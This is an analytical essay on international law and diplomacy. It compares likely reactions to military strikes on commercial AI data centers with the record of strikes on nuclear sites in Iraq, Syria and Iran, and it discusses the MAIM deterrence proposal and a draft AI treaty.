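# Would the world react to strikes on commercial AI data centers as it did to strikes on nuclear sites?

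## The question, the rules on force and a test case

An AI data center is a complex of buildings full of specialized chips, on which companies train artificial intelligence models and run them for customers. Private companies own most of these sites. No treaty deals specifically with them, and no international agency inspects them. Some strategists expect governments to threaten such sites, and in the last resort to bomb them, if a rival seems about to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. They compare this with the use of force against nuclear programs. States have bombed nuclear facilities several times since 1981, so there is a record of how other governments, the United Nations Security Council and international lawyers respond. Whether they would respond the same way to a bombed data center depends on both law and politics, and political reactions do not always follow the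 law.

### Why a state might strike

The best-known version of the argument is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them and might neutralize its rivals' nuclear deterrent. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everybody. Either risk gives rivals a reason to act before the project finishes. Hendrycks and his coauthors also think sabotage is fairly easy. They conclude that any bid for AI dominance will meet sabotage, and that governments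 which understand this will hold back, somewhat as nuclear powers do.

The authors rank forms of sabotage by severity. Espionage is the lowest, followed by covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them. Only "broader hostilities" rank higher, such as attacks on many data centers at once or threats against assets unrelated to AI. The authors call bombing data centers "likely unnecessary". They want governments to improve their cyberattacks to avoid bombing, to build AI campuses far from cities, and to accept inspections that would separate dangerous projects from everyday services.

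Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's own Iranian comparison is Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, which belongs on the covert rung of the escalation ladder. In September 2025, three months after American bombers hit Iranian nuclear sites, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) made a broader comparison, describing MAIM as preemption "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Only Hendrycks signed both texts, so it would be unfair to attribute this broader comparison to Schmidt and Wang.

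*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an older proposal for such strikes. In a 2023 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that its signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium. Such a strike would enforce a rule shared by the signatories, whereas under MAIM a single worried state can decide to strike on its own.

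Critics doubt that the scheme would hold. It is unclear, according to Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, whether its proponents are predicting sabotage or recommending it, and he argues that AI lacks what made nuclear deterrence work, such as clear red lines and a good view of what the other side is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four futures and rated a world of mutual sabotage threats high for the risk of war and middling for the risk of losing control of AI. (They also work at MIRI, and they favor an agreed global halt.)

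Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they themselves think a bid for dominance through it can count as an act of war. They expect norms to shift as officials grasp the stakes, after which governments will have little trouble justifying sabotage at home and abroad. This forecast of how the world will react is the part of the debate that matters most here. It may be right, but the logic of deterrence doesn't guarantee it, and the obvious way to test it is to look at the record of past strikes.

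### When a state may use force

The basic prohibition is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945, which obliges members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or independence of any state. On almost any reading, a government that bombs a building in another country has used force against that country, whatever its aim and whoever owned the building. Lawyers recognize three exceptions.

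One is consent, as when Iraq asked the United States and others in 2014 to help fight the Islamic State on its territory. Consent will rarely matter for data centers, since a government that wanted one on its soil shut down could send its own police or cut the power. The airstrike Yudkowsky describes would hit a country that had declined to sign a treaty. A treaty does not bind countries outside it, so its members could not consent on that country's behalf.

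The Security Council can also authorize force under Article 42 once it has found a threat to the peace, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision. They include the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, and either one seems unlikely to vote for the destruction of its own companies' data centers.

The remaining justification is self-defense, and nearly every real argument depends on it. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on this right must report to the Security Council immediately, and those letters are often the best evidence of the legal case a government was willing to make officially. The state must also show that force was necessary, meaning that no other means was left, and must keep its response proportionate.

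An armed attack is narrower than a use of force. The case usually cited for this distinction is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had backed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined its harbors, and claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose own rebels were getting weapons through Nicaragua. The Court used "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks, the gravest forms of force, from less grave ones. A large armed raid across a border qualifies as an armed attack, but a mere frontier incident does not. The Court held that supplying weapons to rebels might be unlawful on other grounds but was not an armed attack, so it rejected the American claim. Under this ruling, a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to answer with force in self-defense. The United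 States has never accepted this limit, and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right.

Read literally, "occurs" covers only an attack already under way. Many states nonetheless accept self-defense against an imminent attack, one that is about to begin, but they dispute how close it must be. The classic formula comes from Daniel Webster, who as American secretary of state argued with Britain over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces had burned in 1837 because it supplied rebels in Canada. He demanded a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some governments, including the American and British, now read imminence more loosely and consider how grave the attack would be and whether they would have a later chance to stop it.

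A preventive strike is one made when no attack is under way or imminent, to stop a threat that may arise later. Few states defend such strikes as lawful. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, wrote in a 2005 report that Article 51 of the UN Charter covers imminent threats and that latent ones are for the Security Council to handle.

Writers on MAIM use these words loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage", and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes their scenario as a "disarming preventive strike". Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, expect powerful states to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an "imminent threat" to their existence. In the law of self-defense, however, "imminent" refers to an attack. A training run may be a week from completion even though nobody has decided to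 attack, and a lawyer would want much more justification before treating the finished model as an attack.

Everything so far concerns whether a state may use force at all. Humanitarian law governs how the fighting is done, whoever was right to start it, and lawyers judge the two separately. It allows forces to aim only at military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. This test is hard to apply to data centers because, as *Clouds of war* (2026) points out, the same halls can carry military and civilian work. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote the paper after drones hit three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. It concluded that a facility with both kinds of user may be a lawful target if it passes the test. Even if a data center passes, the state that bombed it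 may still have started the war illegally. And a state with every right to defend itself breaks humanitarian law if it bombs a purely civilian site.

### What counts as a reaction

"How would the world react?" can mean at least three things.

A reaction can be a legal judgment on whether the strike broke the rules. The International Court of Justice can give one if it has jurisdiction, but so can a foreign ministry's lawyers or a group of professors, and it often has no practical effect. A reaction can also be official condemnation, such as a government's statement, a vote in the General Assembly or a Security Council resolution. Diplomats choose the words carefully, and a call for "restraint on all sides" after a bombing is much weaker than calling the bombing unlawful. Or it can be a material response that harms the attacker, such as sanctions, a halt to arms deliveries or armed retaliation.

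A strike can be unlawful and still draw little condemnation or few practical consequences. When Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, no exception to the UN Charter's ban on force clearly covered the raid, yet hardly any government protested. Such silence is hard to interpret, because a government may keep quiet if it approves, if it needs the attacker's help with something else, or if it would like to do the same one day. Governments can also condemn a strike loudly and keep dealing with the attacker as before.

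A state that truly believed a rival's AI threatened its survival would probably care little about a hostile UN vote, but sanctions or a counterstrike might matter a lot to it. So the forecast that norms will come to tolerate sabotage could be wrong about the law but right about the consequences that could deter an attacker, or vice versa.

### Who has a stake in an AI campus

A large site can involve several governments and a dozen companies, as the biggest project in the Gulf does. Its two names cause confusion, even among officials. The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is the master plan, with up to 5 gigawatts of data centers on about 26 square kilometers. Stargate UAE is the campus's first phase, of 1 gigawatt, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*,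 reported a price of more than $30 billion for a 5-gigawatt Stargate, but Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion as the price of the first gigawatt alone. If Reuters is right, the whole campus would presumably cost several times the minister's figure.

One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At full load, the first phase would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers do now, by The National's estimate, and the full campus would raise national demand by a quarter. State-backed utilities supply the power. Two of them, Taqa and Ewec, are building a $980 million, 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant specifically for data centers.

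G42, an Emirati technology group, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it with Nvidia's chips, according to the official launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. Describing the cluster as privately owned needs qualification, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

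Investment flows in both directions between the United States and the Gulf. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for American chips. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Gulf sovereign funds now finance American AI infrastructure more widely. A missile that hit a data center campus in the United States might well destroy Emirati investments.

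Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with potential tenants including Google, Microsoft and AMD. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes the UAE's ambassador in Washington as saying that the campus could "serve roughly half the world's population". The claim is promotional, but it shows that the planners hope to serve many foreign users. Military users seem likely as well. Reuters' sources place the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and say that officials may put the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

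Most of the campus is still a plan. The first phase was due to be completed in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). In August 2026 G42's data-center company, Khazna, said only that it would hand over capacity before the end of the year, and that two buildings of 100 megawatts each now had walls and roofs (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October The National could not establish how far the work had got. The Iran war, in which Iranian forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target, had prompted a redesign. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead with more protection, and the remaining 4 gigawatts to be spread over several sites, some underground. G42 says that work is progressing as planned.

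### The test case

Real campuses come with too many local peculiarities to reason from cleanly, so the following case is invented.

| State | Role | Connection with the campus |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attacking state | None; A wants to stop a training run there |
| B | Host state | The 1-gigawatt campus stands on B's territory |
| C | Home state | A company incorporated in C owns the campus, and C's armed forces rent 5 percent of its capacity |
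| D | Investor's state | A fund from D provided 40 percent of the finance |
| 30 states | Customers' states | Firms and public bodies there rent computing power |

A is at peace with all of them until its missiles destroy the campus. The campus belongs to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, and the training run that worries A is the company's own.

In Abu Dhabi, the host's own national champion builds the site and foreign companies operate it. In the test case the owner is foreign, so that the host state and the home state are different governments with different grievances. The military share is deliberately small. Fifty megawatts is enough to make the campus a dual-use facility and start an argument about whether it is a military objective, but too little for anyone to mistake it for a base. A would have struck even if C's armed forces had rented no chips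 there, and it cannot easily use their tenancy to claim self-defense afterwards.

B has the clearest complaint. The missiles crossed its border and wrecked buildings on its soil, and Article 2(4) protects it even if foreigners owned every machine inside. C suffered the heavier loss, because its leading AI company lost its largest site and the model it was training there, although nothing landed on C's territory.

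## How treaty status and inspections shaped reactions to nuclear strikes, and what AI lacks

Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran to stop what they took to be weapons programs. All three countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The treaty also requires these states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. The three countries had very different records with the inspectors, and the reactions to the strikes also differed greatly. If these records explain the reactions, B, the host state in the test case, has no record that could shape the reaction in the same way, because nobody inspects its data center.

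| | Iraq, Osirak (1981) | Syria, al-Kibar (2007) | Iran (June 2025) | Iran (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the treaty? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | In force, good record | In force, but Syria hid the reactor | In force, long disputes | In force on paper, but no access to the bombed sites |
| Finding of breach | None | 2011, four years after the raid | 12 June 2025, a day before the first strikes | The 2025 finding still stood |
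| Builder and money | French companies, Iraqi money | Syria, with North Korean help according to Washington | Iran, partly from foreign designs | Same |
| Deaths | Ten Iraqis, one Frenchman | No confirmed figure | 1,060 in the whole war, by Iran's count | Over 1,300 in Iran by 6 March, by Iran's count |
| Security Council | Condemned the raid, 15–0 | Did nothing | Met, adopted nothing | Condemned Iran's retaliation, but not the strikes |
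| Major states | US voted to condemn and delayed aircraft | Nearly all silent | Split | Split |
| IAEA | Board condemned the raid | Director criticized the raid; Board later found a breach | Director called attacks on peaceful sites unlawful | Board reported Iran to the Security Council |

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. French companies had built it under an agreement between France and Iraq, and Iraq had paid for it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, Damien Chaussepied. Israel announced the raid the next day and called it self-defense, saying Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs.

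Iraq could point to its IAEA record in response. The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487* (1981) twelve days after the raid. In the preamble, the Council noted that Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1970 and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, that the IAEA had testified that these safeguards were working satisfactorily, and that Israel had never joined the treaty. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favor.

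The Security Council could have condemned Israel's raid even if Iraq had not joined the treaty or accepted inspections. It quoted Article 2(4) and found a "clear violation of the Charter", and it could have done the same for a bombed steelworks. But Iraq's record took away Israel's best excuse. It also let the Council treat the raid as an injury to everybody who relied on inspections, a serious threat to "the entire IAEA safeguards regime". Governments that disliked Saddam Hussein could object for their own reasons, since many of them had reactors under the same system. The Council also affirmed the right of Iraq and all other states to peaceful nuclear programs, and called on Israel to open its own facilities to the inspectors.

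The American vote is weaker evidence than it looks that Iraq's record mattered. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, said her government considered the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. She had also negotiated with Iraq's foreign minister to keep sanctions out of the text.

In the resolution, the Council considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress" for the destruction, for which Israel had acknowledged responsibility. It specified no amount of compensation, court or deadline, and Israel paid Iraq nothing.

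Washington also held back four F-16 fighters that were about to leave for Israel. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told Congress that Israel might have broken a 1952 agreement that allowed it to use American weapons only for self-defense. After Israeli planes bombed Beirut in July, the administration delayed more aircraft, and it released them all in mid-August. This was the most concrete American penalty for the raid. It lasted about ten weeks, and from July it was also a response to the Beirut bombing. The IAEA's members cut off technical assistance to Israel that autumn. France, which had lost a citizen and a prestigious export, condemned the raid and talked to Iraq for years about rebuilding the reactor, but never rebuilt it.

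Iraq's clean record was only as reliable as the inspections behind it. Roger Richter, who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told a US Senate committee that same month that Iraq could have evaded the inspections, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons program. Historians disagree about how much of that program the raid provoked. None of this affected the 1981 vote, because the Council relied on the best neutral testimony then available.

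### The Syrian reactor, 2007

Israeli jets destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, on 6 September 2007. Israel did not admit the raid until 2018. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, denied that it had a reactor, and cleared the site. Few countries other than North Korea protested. In April 2008 the United States published its evidence that the building had been a reactor, built with North Korean help. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticized Washington for sharing its information so late, and Israel for bombing before his inspectors could examine the site. In 2011 the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

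When governments kept quiet about the strike on Syria's reactor in September 2007, most had little information and, more importantly, Syria was not asking for help. It could not demand a condemnation without admitting that it had built a reactor in secret. Syria's breach of the rules seems to have limited the reaction mainly by keeping Syria itself quiet. The breach may also have made other governments less willing to object, but the finding that Syria had broken the rules came almost four years later.

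### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the reasons. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared, and since 2019 Iran had failed to explain them credibly. The agency had concluded that the sites were part of a secret program that ran until the early 2000s, and it could not say where some of the material had gone. Diplomats told Reuters, in a story carried by MyJoyOnline, that nineteen countries voted in favor, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained.

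Israel attacked the day after the Board's finding, and American bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Board had found that Iran would not account for old nuclear material and that the agency therefore couldn't rule out diversion. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. In the same resolution, it backed the talks then under way between Iran and the United States and put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council, the last step in the procedure. Nothing in the treaty or the safeguards agreement allows a member to bomb a violator.

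Governments split along roughly predictable lines. On 16 June the leaders of the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and repeated that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. They did not mention the Board's finding from four days earlier, although it seemed to support their position. Russia, China and most Arab governments condemned the attack. In July the leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Iran, called the strikes a violation of international law and complained specifically that some had hit peaceful sites under full IAEA safeguards. The Security Council met but adopted nothing. In September the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted came back into force at the request of Britain, France and Germany, a move Russia and China rejected.

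On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much broader attack on Iran, killing its supreme leader on the first day. According to Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026), they hit missile facilities, naval assets and top officials as well as nuclear infrastructure. Iranian health officials said at least 175 people died at one school. Iran struck back at Israel and at neighbors that host American bases. Because nuclear sites were one of several kinds of target, we can infer only a little about what a government thought of bombing them from its reaction to the war.

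The Security Council met the same day at the request of China, Russia, France, Bahrain and Colombia (Zhang, *UN Security Council convenes emergency meeting after strikes on Iran*, 2026). Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, called his country's actions lawful and pointed to past UN resolutions that Iran had ignored (Malay Mail, *UN Security Council divided as US, Israel, Russia, China and Gulf States*, 2026). The Secretary-General and Russia condemned the attacks, while China's response was milder (PBS, *UN chief condemns U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran during emergency Security Council meeting*). Most members did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel (PassBlue, *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran*, 2026).

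On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on its Gulf neighbors and Jordan but left out the attacks that had started the war. Thirteen members voted in favor, Russia and China abstained, and 136 states had co-sponsored the text. A rival Russian draft, which urged all parties to stop without naming any of them, won four of the nine votes it needed. According to Security Council Report, several members wanted the Council to work from the text of the countries that Iran was hitting.

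IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi held that any armed attack on nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute, according to what the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the text of his November 2026 report (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). The wording goes back to resolutions that the agency's member states passed in the decade after the strike on Osirak, so peaceful nuclear sites have their own protective norm in addition to the general ban on force.

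The Board kept pressing Iran. In November 2025 it urged Iran to provide information about its enriched uranium, and Iran then cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, as Davenport reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, to deplore a year without access to the uranium. The text of that decision, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), does not mention the bombing. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, although the agency acknowledged that the attacks had "created an unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Russia and China tried and failed to block the Council meeting that followed, where Iran's deputy ambassador criticized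 the Council for its silence about the strikes, according to *יו"ר סבא"א* (2026) from the Israeli news site Davar.

Iran's record got worse partly as a result of the strikes. Inspectors left because of the bombing, Iran then kept them out, and the Board held Iran responsible for their absence. That is correct under the safeguards agreement, which Iran has no right to suspend, but the attackers helped produce some of the evidence now cited against Iran.

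### What so few cases can show

Four episodes in three countries are too few to isolate one cause, and two of the episodes belong to the same long dispute. The effect of a country's inspection record also cannot be separated from the effects of several other possible causes.

Secrecy explains the muted reaction to the al-Kibar strike at least as well as Syria's breach does. When the attacker doesn't claim a raid and the victim denies the loss, other governments have little to respond to. The two causes are hard to separate, because Syria kept quiet largely because of the breach. Secrecy doesn't explain why reactions to the strikes on Osirak and Iran differed, since the attackers announced both. It would also matter little in the test case, since A couldn't hide a missile strike on a 1-gigawatt campus and thirty countries would notice the outage.

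An ongoing war matters more than the usual telling of Osirak suggests. Iranian jets had bombed the same complex on 30 September 1980, a week into the Iran–Iraq war. Iraq was in the treaty and under safeguards then too, and the Security Council passed no resolution about the raid. It is the closest thing to a controlled comparison that history offers, with the same site and the same clean record about eight months apart. It isn't perfect, because the Iranian bombs did little damage and the Council may have seen no point in singling out one raid in a big war. Still, a good record clearly wasn't enough by itself to produce a condemnation. The 2026 strikes fit as well, since they vanished into a larger war almost immediately. The June 2025 strikes fit less neatly, because they began the fighting. (Israel and Iran had exchanged fire twice in 2024.)

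Israel took part in all four episodes, so attitudes toward Israel can't explain why the reactions differed. American participation can explain part of the difference. In 1981 the United States was willing to condemn an ally, but in 2025 and 2026 it was an attacker itself and could veto any resolution against it, whatever Iran's record. The Security Council's failure to condemn the later strikes is therefore almost no evidence about whether safeguards mattered. The Russian draft resolution of March 2026 is better evidence, because it fell five votes short and so failed without a veto.

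The targets also differed in diplomatic standing. In 1981 Iraq had Arab support, French contracts and improving relations with Washington. Syria had few friends in 2007, and Iran in 2026 was firing on its neighbors while the Security Council deliberated. The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026) records what governments said after another exchange of strikes in June 2026. Bahrain counted 808 attacks on itself, Panama protested about a tanker under its flag, and Greece and Denmark defended freedom of navigation. Russia called Iran's conduct self-defense. Governments mostly raised harm to themselves or their friends. Separating the effect of standing from that of inspections would require a strike on a popular target with a bad inspection record, and there hasn't been one.

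I think the inspection record mainly affects what a government can say about a strike and how many others can say the same. In 1981, fifteen governments that often disagreed could all support a text based on it. In 2025, both camps could have cited it, but only the BRICS leaders did. There is much less reason to think it determined what anyone did to the attacker, since even in the strongest case the American penalty was little more than withholding some fighter jets for ten weeks.

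### A data center has no file

Suppose that friendly diplomats try to write a Resolution 487 for B. They can keep the opening condemnation, because Article 2(4) protects a data center as much as a reactor, and they can keep the clause on redress. But they can't reproduce the clauses about treaty membership and inspections. B can't say that it belongs to the relevant treaty or has accepted inspections, and no agency can testify that the training run was what C's company claimed it was. Because no inspection system exists, the Council can't describe A's missiles as a threat to one or call on A to submit its own data centers to one. Perhaps the drafters could borrow the clause upholding every state's right to "technological and nuclear development". In the nuclear field, however, treaty members get peaceful technology in return for giving up weapons, and B has made no such concession.

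A has the same problem in justifying its strike. Its letter to the Security Council can't cite a rule that B or C's company broke, because no treaty forbids training a frontier model, and no existing body could find a breach if one did. Waltz could cite two decades of resolutions. Hendrycks and Khoja leave out this big difference when they compare MAIM to the American strikes on Iran. A would have to rely on its own intelligence about a private company's computers. Diplomats remember that the best-known attempt to persuade the Council with national intelligence, the American presentation on Iraqi weapons in 2003, turned out to be wrong.

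Better spying would give A only limited help. Barnett and Scher think that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only if each side can see the other's projects well, and they warn that this could change as the technology does. They add that security at the leading projects must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments look in. MIRI argues that the plan to get inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because the threat needs a red line that A can monitor, and A can't monitor it without those inspections.

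The lack of a neutral inspection record hurts both the attacker, A, and the state it strikes, B, though probably not equally. Legally, A suffers more, because a state that uses force has to justify it, while B is protected without needing inspectors to certify its data centers. Politically, B may lose more than it seems to. Each state's allies will support it regardless, but unaligned governments would have no neutral finding to rely on, and after the nuclear strikes those governments made the difference between a unanimous vote and a split one.

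### The nearest instruments

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest to a general AI treaty. It requires its members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defense, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A conference of the members follows up on it, but there are no inspectors. C's company could train the largest model in history without breaching the convention, and C's military tenancy falls outside it. The United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it, but China took no part in the negotiations.

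In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If A and C were those two countries, they would at least have somewhere to take a complaint before a strike. However, the channel creates no duty to stop a training run, and nobody on either end has the authority to rule that a run was illegal.

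### What a treaty with inspectors would change

The most detailed attempt to fill the gap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft text with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team. They admit that the political will for it does not exist, and they repeated this when the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The draft is still useful as a thought experiment because it specifies what members may do to a violator, which most arms-control treaties leave vague.

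Under the core rule, members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². By 2025, several models had already exceeded the higher limit. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The campus in the test case would hold many thousands of times that much computing power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that members would presume unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. With that presumption, A would no longer have to prove after a strike what C's company intended, only that the run was too big, which an inspector can check.

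Under the draft agreement, a member with a suspicion notifies the other side, which must acknowledge within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, an Executive Council can send inspectors, and the host must let them in within 24 hours. In principle, neutral inspectors could be inside B's campus about a week after a complaint. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military action to destroy AI hardware. Except in an emergency, Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

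A member doesn't need a finding to act, though. Article XII of the draft lets it act on "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence in breach of its limits, or is about to. The member judges the evidence itself and publishes a statement of what it hit and why, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues defend this as realism, since no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its survival requires. They may be right, but the provision loses much of what made Iraq's record valuable in 1981, when the neutral testimony came from people with no part in the raid and existed before the bombs fell. An attacker whose evidence is reviewed only after the strike is in much the same position as Israel in 2007.

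The Executive Council would also start with only two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus to order an inspection. If C is one of them, it can block the inspection. The companion draft has a council of fifteen that orders inspections by majority vote, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on it but no vetoes. This design is better for catching a violation by a great power, which also makes it harder to imagine a great power signing it. Its authors say they are not well versed in international law.

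The clause that would change reactions most is the members' promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If B, C, D and the customers' states had all joined, A could strike an illegal training run and most of the injured governments would already have promised not to respond in these ways. No nuclear treaty contains a similar promise, and it is unclear whether this one would hold. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter override duties under any other treaty, so members can't use a treaty to exempt themselves from the ban on force. They might argue that B consented in advance. The African Union has a comparable rule, which lets it intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide, but lawyers still dispute whether such consent survives if the government objects at the time of the intervention. The draft's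 appeal to Article 51 doesn't settle the question, because a group of states cannot turn a training run into an armed attack by declaring it one.

MIRI argues that a coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could contain states that stay outside the agreement. Even if the coalition had that power, a non-member whose data center was destroyed could still complain to the Security Council, as Iraq did.

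The Security Council could do some of this without any treaty. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it authorize force and also impose binding duties beyond those a state has signed up to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium under safeguards, but in Resolution 1737 of 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and the IAEA's Board still cites that order. The Council could likewise forbid AI training above some limit in B and appoint inspectors. If B defied such an order, a strike would look far more like the Iranian case than the Iraqi one, but the defiance would not make it lawful unless the Council had explicitly authorized force.

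Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII among their precedents, along with Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Iraq was plainly breaking binding orders to disarm, but even under that regime, governments disagreed about whether the bombing was legal. Washington and London said older resolutions already authorized force, while Russia and China called the bombing illegal because the Security Council had not approved it.

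Any AI inspectorate would also need hosts willing to let it in, and events of the last two years have made them harder to find. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran told the IAEA inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran has its own reasons to say so. But if anyone asked B's government to open its campus, it would want to know whether the inspectors' reports would protect the site or help A decide when to strike it.

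## Lawful commercial AI work and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons programs

Iraq, Syria and Iran all denied that they were building a nuclear bomb. They often pointed out that Israel had nuclear weapons, but none of them argued that it was acceptable to want one. By contrast, OpenAI and other frontier AI developers publicly say that they are trying to build AI that outperforms humans, and they use that goal to raise money.

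The difference is stigma, a shared judgment that an activity is illegitimate in itself. Stigma is distinct from both illegality and fear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid five countries from keeping nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using one would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. Any leader who used one would still face revulsion almost everywhere, while governments regularly break trade rules without much shame. A government may also fear its neighbor's tanks without thinking it disgraceful to own tanks.

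An attacker benefits if its target carries a stigma. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites after a reported gas attack on the town of Douma. Many lawyers thought the bombing was unlawful, but when Russia asked the Security Council to condemn it, only China and Bolivia voted with Russia. The precedent is limited because the three governments were responding to the alleged use of a banned weapon, while A in the test case would be trying to stop a company from finishing a product.

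### How nuclear weapons became shameful

In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans polled by Gallup approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Eight years later John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained to colleagues about a "tabu" on atomic weapons that he wanted to get rid of. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains why he failed. She compares American decisions in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War, and argues that fear of retaliation can't account for all of them, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. In her account, protest movements and governments without the bomb made its use seem barbaric, and officials gradually came to share that view or at least to expect a terrible outcry.

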